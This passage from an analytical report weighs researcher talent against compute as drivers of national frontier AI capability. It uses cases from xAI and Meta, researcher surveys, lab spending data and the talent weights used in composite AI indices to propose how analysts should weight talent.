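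xAI is therefore a case of money buying a great deal of compute for a small group that already knew how to train large models. It doesn't show that chips can replace such people. It does show that a company can start without an established research organisation and, with enough chips, come close to the best models in two years.

### Meta: money into researchers

Meta, by contrast, had plenty of chips and a large research staff, and in July 2024 its best model was only one point behind the frontier. Nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind, with the same score as DeepSeek's V3.

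A shortage of compute can't explain this, because Meta trained Maverick with about a 17th of the compute it had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had also announced a much larger version called Behemoth, but did not release it in the following year. The loss of experienced people is a more likely cause. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had left the company.

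Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by spending on people. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data supplier Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to one 24-year-old researcher. At $30,000 each, the same money would buy about 8,000 H100s, a twelfth of the number in the original Colossus. Meta already had far more chips than that, so hiring the researcher may well have been the better use of the money.

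The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, nine months after the group was formed. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked the model behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. Until Muse Spark's release, Meta's best model was at a level OpenAI had passed almost 19 months earlier.

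Some of this recovery would have happened without the hiring campaign, because all the labs were improving. Alibaba provides a rough comparison. When Llama 4 came out, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen2.5-Max, scored 133.4, almost the same as Maverick. When Muse Spark came out, Alibaba's best model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 149.4. The extra gain at Meta was

(154.6 − 133.0) − (149.4 − 133.4) = 5.6 points,

or about five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The estimate is fragile. Alibaba released a much better model, Qwen3, three weeks after Llama 4, and starting the comparison there would double Meta's extra gain. Muse Spark's own score could also be three points too high. And Alibaba had less access to good chips, so some of the difference probably comes from compute.

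Meta has since moved closer to the frontier. In October 2026, 14 months after it began to overhaul its AI work, it released Muse Wonder Full. The model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Meta's second place may depend on the choice of tests, however, because GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on that index but shares first place with Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Wang called the Wonder models "true frontier models" in an interview for Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, but two months earlier a Meta employee had told Axios that the company still felt behind.

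The hires were not the only reason for Muse Wonder's performance, because Meta also trained it at Prometheus, a new gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model, which takes compute as well as skill to build. Muse Spark is probably better evidence of what the new people added, because Meta presented it as a test of a redesigned architecture before building larger models.

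Other labs were also catching up, but without hiring campaigns on this scale. According to Artificial Analysis, Moonshot and Zhipu came within ten points of first place during the same six weeks in June and July 2026 that Meta and xAI did. Whatever helped all four labs at once, such as methods spreading from the leaders, had little to do with Meta's pay offers.

### What organisation adds, and what a country could buy

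Meta's decline and recovery are hard to explain by the number of its researchers. The leaked list of the new group's first members had only a few dozen names, far too few to show up in a national count. Meta also put a new leader in charge and, by its own account, rebuilt its software from first principles. From one company's experience, we can't tell whether better organisation could have achieved much of the recovery with the people Meta already had, or whether the new hires insisted on changes that the old managers would have resisted.

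Public information about Meta's spending, including whom it was hiring and what it was building, still gave a better idea of where it would be by April than the quality of its existing models did. Some months before Muse Spark, the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked five American labs by model quality and put Meta last, calling Llama 4 "a bust", which was fair at the time. Talent seems to be a better predictor when it means a few experienced people joining a lab with chips than when it means a country's total.

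Google may become a test of the opposite change, a loss of researchers. By August 2026 it had lost several leading researchers, including its chief scientist, and had suffered setbacks with its Gemini models. Two months later Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. The departures may still prove harmful, because the people who left may have done much of the work on that model. At Meta, most of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left before the effect became obvious.

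The timing also bears on whether China's growing number of researchers will produce better models in three to five years. Meta's hires took nine months to produce a competitive model, and xAI's founders took about two years, during which they had to build a company and a data centre. Experienced researchers with enough chips evidently don't need five years. A long delay is more plausible for new graduates, who still have to learn how to train large models. A country's recent growth in talent should therefore improve its models sooner if the growth comes from experienced people returning from abroad.

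A country can't buy talent as easily as a company can. Many of Meta's recruits came from other American labs, so hiring them strengthened Meta without adding to the number of researchers in the United States. The recruits have not raised the country's frontier capability, because Meta has not overtaken the best American lab, and their departure may have slowed the labs they left. A government has to attract people from abroad, as the United Arab Emirates hopes to do, and high pay may not be enough if the best researchers can't get visas or don't want to move.

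Both companies could also buy roughly as many advanced chips as they could afford and power, so neither case shows what the same researchers would have achieved with a tenth of the compute. Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying chips this freely.

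## What researchers say limits them and what labs spend money on

Another way to look for the binding constraint is to ask AI researchers, who know whether a lack of colleagues, data or chips is holding up their projects. Researchers may like to think that researchers matter most, which could bias their answers. Lab spending provides a check, because a lab that runs short of something will usually buy more of it if it can.

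### A survey from before ChatGPT

CSET surveyed American AI researchers in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It reported the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) presented them again at an AI conference. Both publications use the same survey answers, as CSET's online repository confirms, so they count as one piece of evidence.

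CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If it wrote to everyone on the list, about 1.7 percent responded. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

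| Question | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of my most significant project | 90 | 51 | 52 |
| My first spending priority if my budget doubled | 52 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32 | 47 | 59 |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35 | 44 | 40 |

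The first two rows are why people often cite the survey to argue for the importance of talent. The second row is better evidence because it shows what researchers would buy more of if their budget doubled. Something can be important to a project without being scarce.

The last two rows support talent counts much less, because "talent" there means more researchers in the field. Only 35 percent strongly agreed that more researchers would drive progress over the next decade, the lowest share for any of the five factors. Better algorithms came first with 53 percent. The respondents valued skill highly but didn't expect much from having more researchers. They also expected compute to matter less than before, but the leading labs have since invested heavily on the opposite assumption. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET itself warned of some self-interest and self-importance in such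 answers.

Respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or colleagues than for lack of compute. 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, though 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. In an interview for AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explained that academics without much compute had already chosen fields and projects that needed little. A researcher who gave up on large language models years earlier because of the cost would therefore not report compute as a problem in the survey.

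CSET found that heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough in future, changed their plans more often for lack of it, and more often named it as their top budget priority. Some of this is self-selection, since people who like compute-intensive methods both use more compute and want more. But every frontier lab is a heavy user, and few if any respondents had worked on that scale. The highest answer on the form was more than 500,000 GPU-hours, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the next category, which began at 50,000. Training DeepSeek's V3, a famously cheap model, took 2.788 million GPU-hours.

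Micah Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the AI field as a whole, not just "a few important but anomalous language models." That is reasonable advice for supporting research in general, but a country's frontier capability depends on those anomalous models, so heavy users' answers are more relevant to it than the average answer.

The general finding still matters because CSET drew most of its sample from people who publish conference papers, whom the Carnegie Endowment also counts. Skill and data seem to limit their work more than chips do, which is another reason to expect talent counts to predict research papers better than frontier models.

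### What people at frontier labs say

Evidence from inside frontier labs comes from much smaller studies. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still described the extent to which compute limits frontier research as "not publicly established."

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading labs. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every colleague had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual pace. With 900 times as much labour, the five expected AI progress to be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time experiments take as the main constraint, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. Another pointed out that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not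 improve GPT-2, so researchers could miss its value if they ran only small experiments. But one thought that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks, was limited more by talent than by compute.

Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the researchers' answers imply that 900 times the labour would make progress about five times as fast. The output elasticity of labour over that range therefore averages ln(5) / ln(900) ≈ 0.24, far below the 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk used. The elasticity could be higher for a 10 percent increase in staff, because the benefit of extra people falls as experiments become the bottleneck.

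In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) collected two informal polls on the opposite question of how progress would change with the same people but more or less compute. The elasticities in the last column are the base-10 logarithms of the change in speed, with the minus sign dropped for cuts in compute.

| Change in compute | Who answered | Speed of research compared with now | Implied output elasticity of compute |
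|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 185 people on Twitter | 1.2 to 2 times, towards the top of that range | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Ten times as much | 6 AI safety researchers | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| A tenth as much | The same group | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| A tenth as much | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier labs | 0.4 times | 0.40 |

The safety researchers expected a cut in compute to slow them far more than an increase would speed them up. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula the two effects would mirror each other, and a cut to a tenth would leave them at 0.85 times their current speed instead of the 0.6 they expected. Fitting the constant-elasticity formula to both answers gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.63, which would make researchers and compute complements. Answers from six people with fairly modest compute needs can't settle the matter. But the question about a cut describes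 the position of a Chinese lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute, so polls that ask only about more compute will understate its handicap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people rather than its median. The typical answer was 6.25 times. A bit more than half of that effect, on a logarithmic scale, would come from choosing better experiments. Since companies already employ some of their best people, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gain from today's mix at 2.5 times, which is more than the typical answer in either poll for ten times the compute.

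The eight respondents were friends of the two forecasters, and no company can hire only people as good as its best. Even so, their answer is the best support in these interviews for the view that talent matters at the frontier, and it concerns the quality of researchers rather than their number. Researchers who pick the right experiments also save compute, so a few of them could partly make up for missing chips in a way that a thousand average researchers could not. A national count of researchers doesn't show how many have this skill.

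By the summer of 2025, some researchers already saw chips as a replacement for colleagues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies. In ten interviews, limited compute came up as a reason for labs to keep their best research models to themselves, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. A former frontier-lab employee suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

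OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that compute was "another gating factor for progress" and might become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The company has reason to say this because it raises huge sums for data centres, but it also reported stronger evidence. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 percent, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. If people or ideas had been the scarce input, more of the chips would have stood idle. However, the extra experiments may have been less valuable, since a lab that has already paid for its chips will want to keep them busy.

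### What the heads of Chinese labs say

Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's problem was never money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek's V3.2 paper attributes part of the gap between open and closed models to too little compute in post-training. Tang Jie has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI quotes him in a discussion of America's data-centre boom and China's trouble getting chips, but he doesn't give a cause in the quoted passage.

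All of them have reasons to emphasise chips. A shortage imposed from abroad is a more comfortable explanation for a lag than weak research, and complaining about it may bring state support at home or looser controls abroad. But Tang sells models in competition with American companies, so he also has a commercial reason not to tell customers that he may be falling further behind.

Chinese companies' purchases are more persuasive evidence. Companies that accept the legal risks and unreliable supply of smuggled chips must expect those chips to be very useful. Demand for researchers appears less desperate, since DeepSeek pays its junior staff much less than American labs pay theirs.

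### When spending reveals what matters

Douglas and Verstyuk took output elasticities from spending shares. That works if a lab minimises its costs and can buy as much labour L and compute K as it likes at fixed prices, w for a researcher and r for a unit of compute. The last dollar spent on each input then adds equally to research effort R:

(∂R/∂L) / w = (∂R/∂K) / r.

Multiplying this out gives

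wL / (wL + rK) = ε_L / (ε_L + ε_K),

where ε_L and ε_K are the output elasticities of researchers and compute. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the elasticities add up to 1 and each equals its share of spending. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula the shares also stay the same when prices change. Otherwise they describe only the lab's current position, and can't show what would happen if it lost most of its chips.

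The rule fails when a lab can't buy as much as it wants. Suppose compute has an elasticity of 0.6, so an unrestricted lab with $100 million spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff. If export controls cut the lab to a tenth of the chips and it keeps its staff, compute falls to $6 million, or 13 percent of its spending. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the elasticity of compute is still 0.6. An analyst who treated spending shares as elasticities would conclude that the lab depended mostly on talent, when it was short of chips.

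### Staff, experiments and final runs

In January 2025, the Council of Economic Advisers put labour at 29 to 49 percent of frontier labs' costs. That share is hard to reconcile with later spending on compute. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. For labour to make up 29 to 49 percent of payroll and that compute combined, OpenAI's payroll would have had to be $3.7 billion to $8.6 billion. That would pay 10,000 to 25,000 people $350,000 each, roughly what a junior researcher there earns. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development anywhere in the thousands or tens of thousands. So either labour's share has fallen, or most of the payroll goes to compensation far above the junior level, including company shares.

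A rough calculation gives a smaller labour share for DeepSeek. The 148 people it credits with research and engineering on V3 would cost $15 million to $30 million a year at junior salaries. At the $2 per GPU-hour rental price DeepSeek uses, 10,000 chips cost $175 million a year, which puts labour at 8 to 14 percent of the total. With the 50,000 chips that Amodei mentioned, it would be 2 to 3 percent. Labour's true share is higher, because senior staff earn more and some of the chips serve customers. Still, DeepSeek seems to have spent most of its money on chips, even though people cite it as proof that talent can replace them.

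The labour share can fall because chips are replacing researchers. It can also fall while researchers remain essential, if each one needs ever larger experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu all use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If good researchers could usually tell from small tests which ideas would work, labs as short of chips as MiniMax and Zhipu would cut back on experiments first. They don't, which suggests that testing ideas takes a lot of compute, even for skilled people.

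The figures are not very precise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that companies may classify the same activity differently, and notes that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Leading labs have also grown a lot since the OpenAI estimate. Anthropic's total compute and its split between experiments and final runs are both less certain than OpenAI's.

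### What pay shows

The table compares a junior researcher's pay, using Epoch AI's figures, with the price of chips, using DeepSeek's rental price. The compute figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and those for DeepSeek come from unconfirmed reports up to January 2025.

| | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Junior researcher's yearly pay | Chips this pay would rent for a year |
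|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | About $350,000 | 20 |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | About $350,000 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 10,000 to 50,000 | $100,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 11 |

DeepSeek pays its junior researchers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, 14 times a year. For someone deciding where to work, American labs pay about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. The gap is larger for the labs, because they compare salaries with the price of chips, which is similar or higher in China. At these prices, a Chinese lab would choose to employ more people per chip than an American lab even without export controls.

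China has about 8.6 times as many top researchers per unit of compute as the United States, but lower pay explains only part of this difference. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a pay gap of 1.75 to 3.5 times would lead labs to employ that many times more researchers per unit of compute. This leaves a factor of roughly 2.5 to 5 to be explained by export controls, scarcer capital and the many Chinese researchers who work at universities. Part of the pay gap may also result from the chip shortage, because a researcher with fewer chips adds less to a lab's output if researchers and chips are complements.

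The best-known researchers get far larger offers. Meta reportedly offered one $250 million over four years, which is more than $60 million a year, or about 180 junior salaries. Offers can get this high when several rich labs want the same person and nobody can train another one quickly. A lab may also be paying to keep that person from a rival or to learn about a former employer's methods, neither of which improves the country's best model.

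Even a large number of such offers can make up a small share of a lab's spending. Fifty researchers at $10 million a year cost $500 million, less than 6 percent of what OpenAI was on course to spend on research and development compute in 2025. If they left together, the lab could lose far more than 6 percent of its progress, because spending shares measure the effect of small changes, not the loss of a whole team. Payroll can therefore be a small share of spending even when a few dozen researchers with rare skills are severely scarce, and those few dozen would barely affect a count of more than 10,000 conference authors.

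## How much weight existing assessments give talent and how to set it

Estimates of how much researchers matter differ between spending figures, surveys and economic models, but anyone scoring a country must still choose a weight for talent. Several organisations publish a *composite index*, which combines talent, compute, money and other measures into one score per country. The weight they give talent depends largely on judgement and on which data are available.

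### Talent's share in current indices

In the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025) compare 25 countries for Harvard's Belfer Center. They give talent and money the most weight in a country's AI score, 20 percent each, because they see skilled people and funding as the foundation of any AI ecosystem. Compute, data and algorithms make up 15 percent each, the accuracy of the country's top models 10 percent, and regulation and international engagement together the last 5.

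Rosenbach and colleagues use indicators that are much cruder than their categories. They measure talent by counting AI publications, and compute by counting machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which misses most of the chips that AI companies use. They call both measures imperfect. They measure data by the number of internet users and broadband connections, an approach close to Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 argument. On these measures, China leads in talent and data, and the United States leads overall.

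A quarter of the score comes from a country's existing models, through the algorithms and accuracy categories. Including these categories is reasonable when describing national strength, but an analyst who wants to predict a country's models has to remove them. Talent makes up 27 percent of the remaining score.

Stanford's tool gives talent much less weight. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) combines 42 indicators for 36 countries. Multiplying its published weights gives 7.6 percent for four talent indicators, 8.8 percent for supercomputers and 15.2 percent for investment and newly funded companies. The talent indicators come from LinkedIn and measure hiring, migration and how common AI skills are among its members, so they don't count researchers. If papers and citations count as talent, as they do in the Belfer index, talent's share rises to 19.5 percent.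 Much of the apparent disagreement between Harvard and Stanford therefore comes from how they define talent.

The Observer's Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media started, covers 93 countries using 108 indicators, Taiwan News reports. Talent is one of seven components, so it would make up about 14 percent of the score if all seven were weighted equally. The talent component covers everyone from leading scientists to developers who put AI to practical use, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*.

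China also has an official index. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which a state research institute, working with Peking University, assessed 46 countries on 41 indicators.

| Index | What stands for talent | Talent's weight | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, 2025 | AI publications | 20 percent | US first overall, China first in talent |
| Stanford, 2024 version | LinkedIn data on skills, hiring and migration | 7.6 percent | 70.06 and 40.17 |
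| Observer | Practitioners of all kinds | One of seven components | US first overall and in talent, China second overall |
| Chinese state institute, 2026 | Includes highly cited conference papers | Part of 41 indicators | 78.44 and 60.49 |

The indices rank the United States first overall but differ on which country leads in talent. The consultancy BCG (2026) compared the United States and China on six inputs and attributed the American lead to talent and capital, while Rosenbach and colleagues found China ahead in talent. *Canada rises to second place in global AI talent ranking* (Sandle, 2026) reports a workforce index that puts Canada ahead of India, Germany and Britain, although Canada produced only one notable model in 2025. Because its sources define AI occupations differently, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) does not merge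 workforce estimates into one ranking, which is probably the right decision.

The two indexes also disagree about whether China is catching up with the United States. On the Chinese index, the American lead fell from 22.0 points in 2023 to 20.0 in 2024 and 18.0 in 2025. On Stanford's index, it rose from 30 points in 2023 to 42 in 2024, according to the newer scores in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Some of that increase may come from a change of method, since *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) revised the set of indicators.

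### Where the weights come from

Four senior members of Stanford's team each weighted the indicators by how important they thought each one was and how good its data were, and the tool uses the median weight. They gave infrastructure 6 out of 10, although they call it critical, because they lacked figures on data centres. They also reduced the weights of the LinkedIn indicators, which cover only about 25 of the 36 countries. The other countries get the median value. These low weights are a sensible response to bad data, but they don't mean that talent or compute matters little.

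Rosenbach and colleagues based their weights on published research, data quality and, where possible, consultations with experts. Neither team reports checking its weights against the models that countries later built. Both acknowledge the uncertainty by letting users change the weights, but this leaves users to decide which weights are right.

Fattorini and colleagues mention three alternatives to expert judgement. Equal weights are simple, but they are as much a choice as any others. Principal component analysis derives weights from how indicators vary together, so it may give more weight to whatever large, rich countries have in common. Regression fits the weights to an outcome, which is closest to what a forecaster needs, but two countries at the frontier are too few to estimate those weights.

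Stanford's scores allow a rough check because they go back to 2017. China ranked first that year, but the United States overtook it in 2018, and American companies went on to build the GPT models. The tool had only 52 percent of its indicators for China in 2017 and 62 percent for the United States, so this is a single wrong ranking based on incomplete data. Since then the tool has ranked the right country first every year, but almost any index that gives weight to American investment would have done the same.

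The rest of the ranking is a worse guide to the frontier. India rose from seventh place to third on the 2024 data, yet it had no notable model in 2025. The size of the gap between countries' scores is no guide either. The United States scored more than twice as high as China, but on the Arena leaderboard in 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). A 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model's answer 56 percent of the time. Stanford's tool predicts frontier models poorly, which is unsurprising because it measures AI activity in general, including legislation and social media posts.

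Stated weights can also differ from the influence an indicator really has. Both teams rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If one country is far ahead on an indicator, the others all score near 0 and the indicator hardly affects their order. Rosenbach and colleagues give the example of an imaginary country that scores 0.07 on talent and 0.54 on international engagement, such as attending summits and signing declarations. Talent has eight times the weight of engagement, but it adds only 1.4 points to the country's total of 6.1, barely more than the 1.35 from engagement.

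### The weight at which China and the United States tie

A *break-even weight* shows how much talent would have to count for a ranking to change. Take an index of talent and compute only, which adds their logarithms:

ln(index) = w · ln(talent) + (1 − w) · ln(compute).

Logarithms make a doubling count the same wherever a country starts. If China has *t* times as much talent as the United States and the United States has *c* times as much compute, the two tie when

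w = ln(c) / (ln(c) + ln(t)).

With a lead of 1.2 to 1 in talent and a deficit of 10 to 1 in compute, China would rank first only if the weight on talent were greater than w = 2.303 / (2.303 + 0.182), or about 93 percent.

The table replaces the round numbers with the Carnegie Endowment's talent shares and two estimates of the compute gap. One is Epoch AI's ratio of 7.2, and the other is a ratio of 5, which assumes that customs records missed all the smuggled chips.

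| Talent measure | China's talent relative to the US | Break-even weight, compute gap of 7.2 | Break-even weight, compute gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of first degree | 4.4 | 57 percent | 52 percent |
| Place of work | 1.2 | 91 percent | 90 percent |
| Place of work, shares reversed | 0.8 | None | None |

The choice of talent measure matters far more here than the uncertainty about chips. The last row swaps the two countries' talent shares, because a count of people who train frontier models might do the same, given how many of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United States then leads on both inputs, so no weight puts China first. Counting people by where they earned their first degree helps China most, because China's share then includes graduates who now work in the United States.

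The break-even weight also depends on how the data are scaled. With the 0-to-1 scaling that Harvard and Stanford use, the weight by place of work is 83 percent instead of 91 if the lowest country is near zero, because a sevenfold gap then counts as only a little worse than a threefold one.

Neither the Belfer index nor Stanford's uses weights close to these. The Belfer index gives talent 20 points and compute 15. At that ratio, China would need 4.4 times as many researchers as the United States to tie on the logarithmic index, and at Stanford's ratio almost ten times as many.

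The economic model of research effort suggests an upper limit for the weight. Suppose that methods never spread between countries, that each country splits its compute between training and research in the same proportion, and that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes methods 1 percent more efficient. Effective compute is then proportional to

compute^(1 + α) × researchers^(1 − α),

where α is the output elasticity of research compute. The exponents add up to 2, so talent's share is (1 − α)/2. That is 40 percent at an α of 0.2 and 15 percent at 0.7. If methods spread immediately, talent's share falls to zero. A weight between 0 and 40 percent is therefore easier to defend than one of 90, though the model is very simple.

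### When a sum gives the wrong answer

Adding up scores for different inputs assumes that a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of another. But estimates of how well researchers and chips can replace each other range from very well to not at all.

The table scores the United States and China in three ways, using the Carnegie and Epoch AI figures. The leader in each input gets a score of 1, so the United States has 0.83 for talent and 1 for compute, and China has 1 for talent and 0.14 for compute. Both averages weight talent and compute equally.

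| Method | What it assumes | US | China | US divided by China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | A surplus fully makes up for a shortage | 0.91 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Geometric average | A surplus helps, but less and less | 0.91 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Lower of the two scores | A surplus is useless | 0.83 | 0.14 | 6.0 |

The United States leads each time, so the dispute affects the margin between these two countries but not their order. For other pairs of countries, it could change the order too. If one country scores 1 on talent and 0.1 on compute, and another scores 0.5 on both, averaging the scores puts the first slightly ahead (0.55 to 0.5), while taking each country's lower score puts the second ahead by a factor of five (0.5 to 0.1).

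The bottom row also assumes that a score of 1 in talent requires a score of 1 in compute. Nobody knows how much compute each researcher needs, so the row is best read as close to the worst case for China.

Rosenbach and colleagues write that limited compute is keeping India and Brazil from using their strengths in talent and data. That makes compute a complement to both, but they still add the scores together. If they are right about compute, another thousand Indian papers would raise India's score without bringing the country closer to building a frontier model.

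An assessment should therefore start with the input that seems scarcest, then state how much the country has of the others. For China today, the scarcest input is compute. For the United Arab Emirates, it may be researchers once the planned data centres open. The scarcest input can also change. 刘 reports that Chinese data centres use about 0.72 percent of the country's generating capacity, a smaller share than in the United States, and that the Chinese grid has spare capacity. If electricity came to limit AI more than chips do, an index built around chips would continue to rate the United States too highly.

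### Different questions need different weights

A forecast of who will have the best model next year should give almost no weight to a national talent count. Most of the chips for that model are already running or on order, and the people who will train it already work at a handful of companies. Current model scores, installed compute and news of senior researchers changing jobs are better guides. Meta took nine months to build a competitive model with new hires and existing chips, so recruitment at one lab can matter within a year.

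The count of AI talent deserves more weight in a forecast for five or ten years ahead, especially if the chip supply may change. According to Stanford HAI, the computing power behind AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and nearly all of it depends on a single Taiwanese manufacturer. At that rate, a country that could buy no more chips would see its share of the world's computing power fall by more than two thirds in a year. China, by contrast, took three years to raise its share of top researchers by half. If war or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, the United States would lose its main way of extending its lead, and domestic chipmaking and the skill to use existing chips well would matter more.

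Even then, a modest lead in people makes up for only a small shortage of chips. China's lead in top researchers, counted by where they work, would offset a compute deficit of 13 percent if talent had a weight of 40 percent, and 3 percent if it had a weight of 15 percent. If all the top researchers with a Chinese first degree worked in China, and all those with an American one worked in the United States, China could lead with a compute deficit of up to 2.7-fold at the higher weight and 1.3-fold at the lower.

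An assessment of which countries can follow the frontier cheaply should give skill the most weight. A follower needs enough compute to train a good model but not the most, so an analyst could treat compute as a threshold and then rank the countries that pass it mainly by how many teams have trained a competitive large model before. Dividing a model's score by its training compute favors almost any smaller model, because scores tend to rise by similar steps each time compute is multiplied by ten. 刘's report that leading Chinese models score 30.4 percent higher than American ones relative to their training compute should therefore be read with care.

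Applying AI widely requires a different kind of talent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy rather than by inventing it first. One of his examples is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemistry but the United States was better at spreading new ways of making machinery, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. By this argument, a useful measure of AI talent would count competent engineers and the universities that can train them.

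Recent figures support Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it. Microsoft finds that the United States leads in frontier models and infrastructure but ranks 24th in the share of working-age people who use AI. South Korea, which has no frontier model, rose from 25th to 18th in that usage ranking in half a year. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) rewards the use of AI in places such as factories, ports and hospitals. It ranks China first, South Korea second and Sweden third, and leaves the United States out of the top eight. The index's weights are one trade publication's choice, and using a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people more productive. But these rankings show that a country's position can change greatly depending on what is measured.

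Many indices were not designed to measure capability at the frontier. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes four of nine indices as measuring only demand for AI, including rankings of how ready governments are to use it. Ding's argument is also weaker if the best models come to do most of the work of applying AI themselves, or if their owners withhold them from other countries, because leading at the frontier would then matter more for diffusion than it did with machine tools.

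### Arguments for heavy and light weights

Talent and the ability to make chips both take a long time to build. People who want talent to count heavily point out that a student who starts university in 2026 will probably not finish a doctorate before the mid-2030s, while xAI installed 100,000 chips in about four months. A country that neglects training therefore can't recover quickly. But xAI could buy its chips because others had spent decades learning to make them, and China has had difficulty producing its own. The engineers who make chips rarely appear in counts of AI researchers.

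Talent is also harder to embargo than chips. Visas and travel limits can restrict people to some extent, but a government can block a shipment more easily than it can stop people from learning or take away what they know. This is a good reason to expect China to stay close to the frontier under export controls, but a weaker reason to expect it to lead, since its rivals can also learn from what Chinese labs publish.

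Researchers' mobility is a reason both for and against giving talent a heavy weight. A country may gain in a few years researchers it would take a generation to train, while its rival loses them. This makes talent policy unusually valuable, but it also makes today's count a poor basis for a long forecast. An analyst who gives talent a heavy weight because researchers can move should forecast migration rather than extrapolate the current count.

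The main argument for giving talent little weight is that the United States and China both have far more researchers than a frontier lab employs, so a few thousand more may change little. But the surplus may not include enough people with the rarest skills, and nobody can tell whether it does from a count of conference papers.

Others would give talent little weight because the data are so bad, which is partly why Stanford's team did. A noisy indicator adds noise to the total, but it would be clearer to keep the weight the analyst believes in and show a wide range for the indicator. Low weights have the better record so far, but that record is based on only two countries, so it isn't strong evidence.

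### A procedure for an analyst

1. **Write down the question, with a date.** "Which country will have the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2028?" has an answer that people can check. "Who is winning?" doesn't. For a question about the frontier, leave existing models out of the inputs and use them as a separate starting point.

2. **Choose the talent indicator before looking at the ranking.** Use place of work for the next few years and first degree with a migration forecast for the 2030s. For adoption, count engineers. If the question is about the frontier, add whatever is known about the staff of the few labs that could get there, and check whether companies that publish little are missing.

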